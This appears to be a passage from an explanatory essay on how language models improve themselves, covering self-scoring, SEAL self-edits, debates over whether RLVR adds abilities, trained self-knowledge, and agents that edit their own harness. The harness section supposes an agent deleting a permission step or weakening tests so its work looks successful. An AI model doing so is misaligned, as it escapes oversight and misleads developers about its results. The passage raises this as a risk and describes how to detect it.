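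Neither use of the score gives the model new information about the world. Huang and colleagues describe sharpening as a way to extract hard-to-reach knowledge already in the model. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from sampled responses and their probabilities needs more samples when the best response is rarer. If the best response has a probability of 1%, for example, 50 samples have a 39% chance of including it.

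Mistakes have more lasting effects when the score guides training. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. A harness that picks the most common answer will usually be wrong, but the right answer will probably be among the samples, where a calculator or a person could find it. Training the model on its most common answer could make the right answer so rare that a later check would not find it. Yax and colleagues found that models can be very confident in errors they make almost every time, so using a model's own confidence as the reward carries this risk.

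### Models that write their own training data

In the sharpening experiments, the model supplied the answers and the scores, but researchers designed the training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more of the work. In its method, SEAL, a model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which is text to train on or instructions for the training. A program then updates the weights.

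In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and wrote a list of facts that followed from it. A program trained the model on the list, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. To improve the lists, the researchers had the model write five for each of 50 passages, and the program reinforced the kind that led to the best answers. The researchers repeated this process once.

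| Training data | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's facts | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's facts | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Practice at writing self-edits raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points when the model learned one passage at a time. In that setting, training on SEAL's self-edits beat training on facts written by the much larger GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 points, too small a gap to mean much, but the gap was larger with 200 passages.

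In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. This is a form of test-time training, in which a program temporarily updates a model's weights using the task at hand. The model saw a few solved examples of a puzzle, then chose which rotated or reflected copies to train on, the size of the weight updates and the number of passes through the data. Without an update, it solved none of the test puzzles. Self-edits led to a right answer 20% of the time before the model had practiced choosing them and 72.5% of the time afterwards.

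This is strategy choice as well as training, since the model picks from a list of options and its pick determines how its weights change. But the test covered only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers also chose only puzzles that the model could solve with the best training settings, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on ARC as a whole.

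SEAL still depends on people for feedback because its rewards come from questions with known answers. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than checking an ordinary answer. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, whereas adding a note to a text memory leaves the old entries intact.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

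Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, but the reward comes from outside it, so RLVR is only partly self-training. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

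Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before RLVR than after.

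Two imaginary problems show how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

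Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The original model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR-trained model on 23 of 25. They conclude that RLVR makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't extend what the original model could do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did add new reasoning patterns.

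*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes what a falling pass@k means. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model produces. Average pass@256 may therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

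Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of math problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began solving some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had originally solved.

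Those changes in individual problems are weak evidence, because a problem could appear to become solvable by luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

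Other findings depend on the training data and the starting model:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began before the model had studied worked solutions. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to reveal the later reversal that Yue and colleagues found.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in pass@256 after a teacher helped with problems near or beyond the model's limit. The teacher's help could have added information, as it does in distillation.
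- *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of linked problems. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems to 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened separate math skills but left accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. The definition of an ability also matters, because a model with unlimited attempts could produce almost any solution by chance. The claim that the original model "could already do it" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. With a practical limit of a few hundred attempts, there is reasonable evidence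 that reinforcement learning can add solutions, especially by combining known skills, but weaker evidence that it adds new kinds of strategy.

Better answers also don't imply better monitoring. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behavior by changing which outputs are likely, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. If this holds more generally, a model could make fewer mistakes after RLVR without having better information about the ones it still makes.

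### Storing a strategy choice in the weights

Reinforcement learning can teach a model which of its existing strategies to use. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) demonstrated this with unfamiliar arithmetic, in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around at 11. In each problem, the model must find either the result of a series of operations or the starting number that leads to a given result. It can work forward through the operations, which suits finding the result, or backward from the end, which suits finding the starting number.

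Researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on worked solutions that used one of two strategies or a random mixture of both. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

| Strategies in the worked solutions | Accuracy on 2–5 steps, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on 6–9 steps, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
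| Both, mixed at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

Before reinforcement learning, the copy that could use both strategies chose between them at random. The training taught it to match the strategy to the problem, which accounted for most of its improvement. It also made fewer mistakes when carrying out the right strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, and the copies that could use only one strategy did not improve on the kind of problem their strategy suited poorly.

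As in the digit-counting example, a harness could have achieved much the same matching of methods to questions without changing the model's weights, by selecting a method based on the question and instructing the model to use it.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Training can also improve the self-assessment that later choices depend on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models on trivia questions. In one conversation, the model answered a question. In a separate conversation, it said whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies:

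| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

The reward for a wrong answer is never higher than the reward for a right one. If the reward depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could get the maximum by answering every question incorrectly and reporting that it knew none of the answers.

The researchers used an evolution strategy, a method that makes many copies of a model with small random changes to their weights. It scores each copy, then moves the original weights toward the changes that scored well. They measured self-knowledge with a type 2 d′:

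type 2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model's output claims knowledge of the answer on questions it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so on questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means the model's claims carry no information about whether its answers are correct.

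Scores rose for all five open models. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and its AUROC from 0.60 to about 0.75. But its accuracy on the trivia questions also rose, from 36% to 51%, and the score does not fully separate self-knowledge from skill. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B is a clearer case because its accuracy hardly changed (42.9% before training and 41.9% after). It claimed to know 58% of the questions it got right both before and after training, but the share of wrongly answered questions it claimed to know fell from 50% to 23%.

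Park and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to other settings. When a new prompt allowed the models to answer "I don't know", the 3-billion-parameter model's decision to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. In another test, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had not been trained to judge its knowledge of them. The model may have been recognizing questions from its training rather than checking whether it could recall the answers, but such recognition would still be information about its own past.

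These models could still answer questions, unlike the adapted copies in the study by Yax and colleagues. After training, such a model can use its better self-assessment to decide when to search or decline to answer, without further changes to its weights.

### When context acts like training

Some researchers argue that learning from examples in the context is a kind of weight update. They point out that changing a layer's input can have the same effect as changing its weights. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and adding examples to the context raises that input from 3 to 4. The output then rises from 6 to 8. Raising the weight to about 2.67 and leaving the input at 3 would also give 8.

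The same is true of a whole layer. If W is its weight matrix, a is its input without the examples and d is the difference they make, then:

W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

The matrix ΔW is the weight update that would have the same effect as the context. But it depends on a, so it differs from one token to the next, and the computer never stores it.

A stronger version of the argument is that training has taught models a procedure for learning from examples, and that this procedure changes their predictions much as a real weight update would. Even if that is true, the procedure is part of the weights θ, which don't change while the model uses the procedure.

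Reading a text and training on it can also have very different effects. In SEAL's first experiment, the model could understand passages in its context, but training directly on a passage raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point when the passage was not in context. Comparing a conversation to training helps explain how a model can learn from it, but a developer still needs to know whether the effect will last after the conversation ends.

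### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own harness. Suppose a coding agent's harness submits the first attempt at each task, and 27% of these attempts work. The agent rewrites the harness to run tests and allow up to three attempts. If the tests catch every mistake and each attempt has an independent 27% chance of working, the success rate rises to 61%. The edit applies to every later task, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

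This is self-modification without training. It is also more than a single choice of strategy, because it changes which choices the system can make later. The new harness could give the model a tool it didn't have before, or stop prompting the model for its confidence. It could also start a training run, if the agent has access to the weights and enough computing power, in which case the system would also change θ.

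A bad edit to the harness can do more harm than a bad choice of strategy because it affects every task until someone reverses it. The agent might remove a step that asks for permission, or weaken the tests so that more of its work appears to succeed. Restoring the old code is easy if someone kept a copy, but it doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. To find out whether an edit helped, a developer needs to compare the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, using tests that the agent can't change.

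### Describing a model's character

People describe models as cautious, overconfident or quick to use tools. In a model with fixed weights, such a trait is a tendency across many contexts, so the model's behavior in one harness is only partial evidence of the trait. Context can change the behavior. One added instruction sharply lowered Llama's accuracy in the study by Sun and colleagues, and memories of harmless sessions made models less careful in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

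The dispositions in the weights did not change in either case. A disposition can include a condition, such as "asks before deleting files, unless its notes suggest that the user dislikes interruptions". The same model may therefore behave in opposite ways in two harnesses while its character stays the same.

Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the harness by testing several models in several harnesses. Suppose model A asks for permission before 95% of deletions in one harness and 60% in another, while model B asks before 80% and 20%. Model A is more cautious than model B in both harnesses, and the second harness makes both models less cautious. None of the four numbers alone measures how cautious a model is.

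Self-training can change a model's dispositions, and the change may appear in every harness that uses the new weights. Editing a harness changes only the behavior of the systems that run it. Such edits can also hide differences between models. If the harness itself asks the user before every deletion, all models will look careful in it, and developers will have to test them in another harness to find out which ones ask without being made to.
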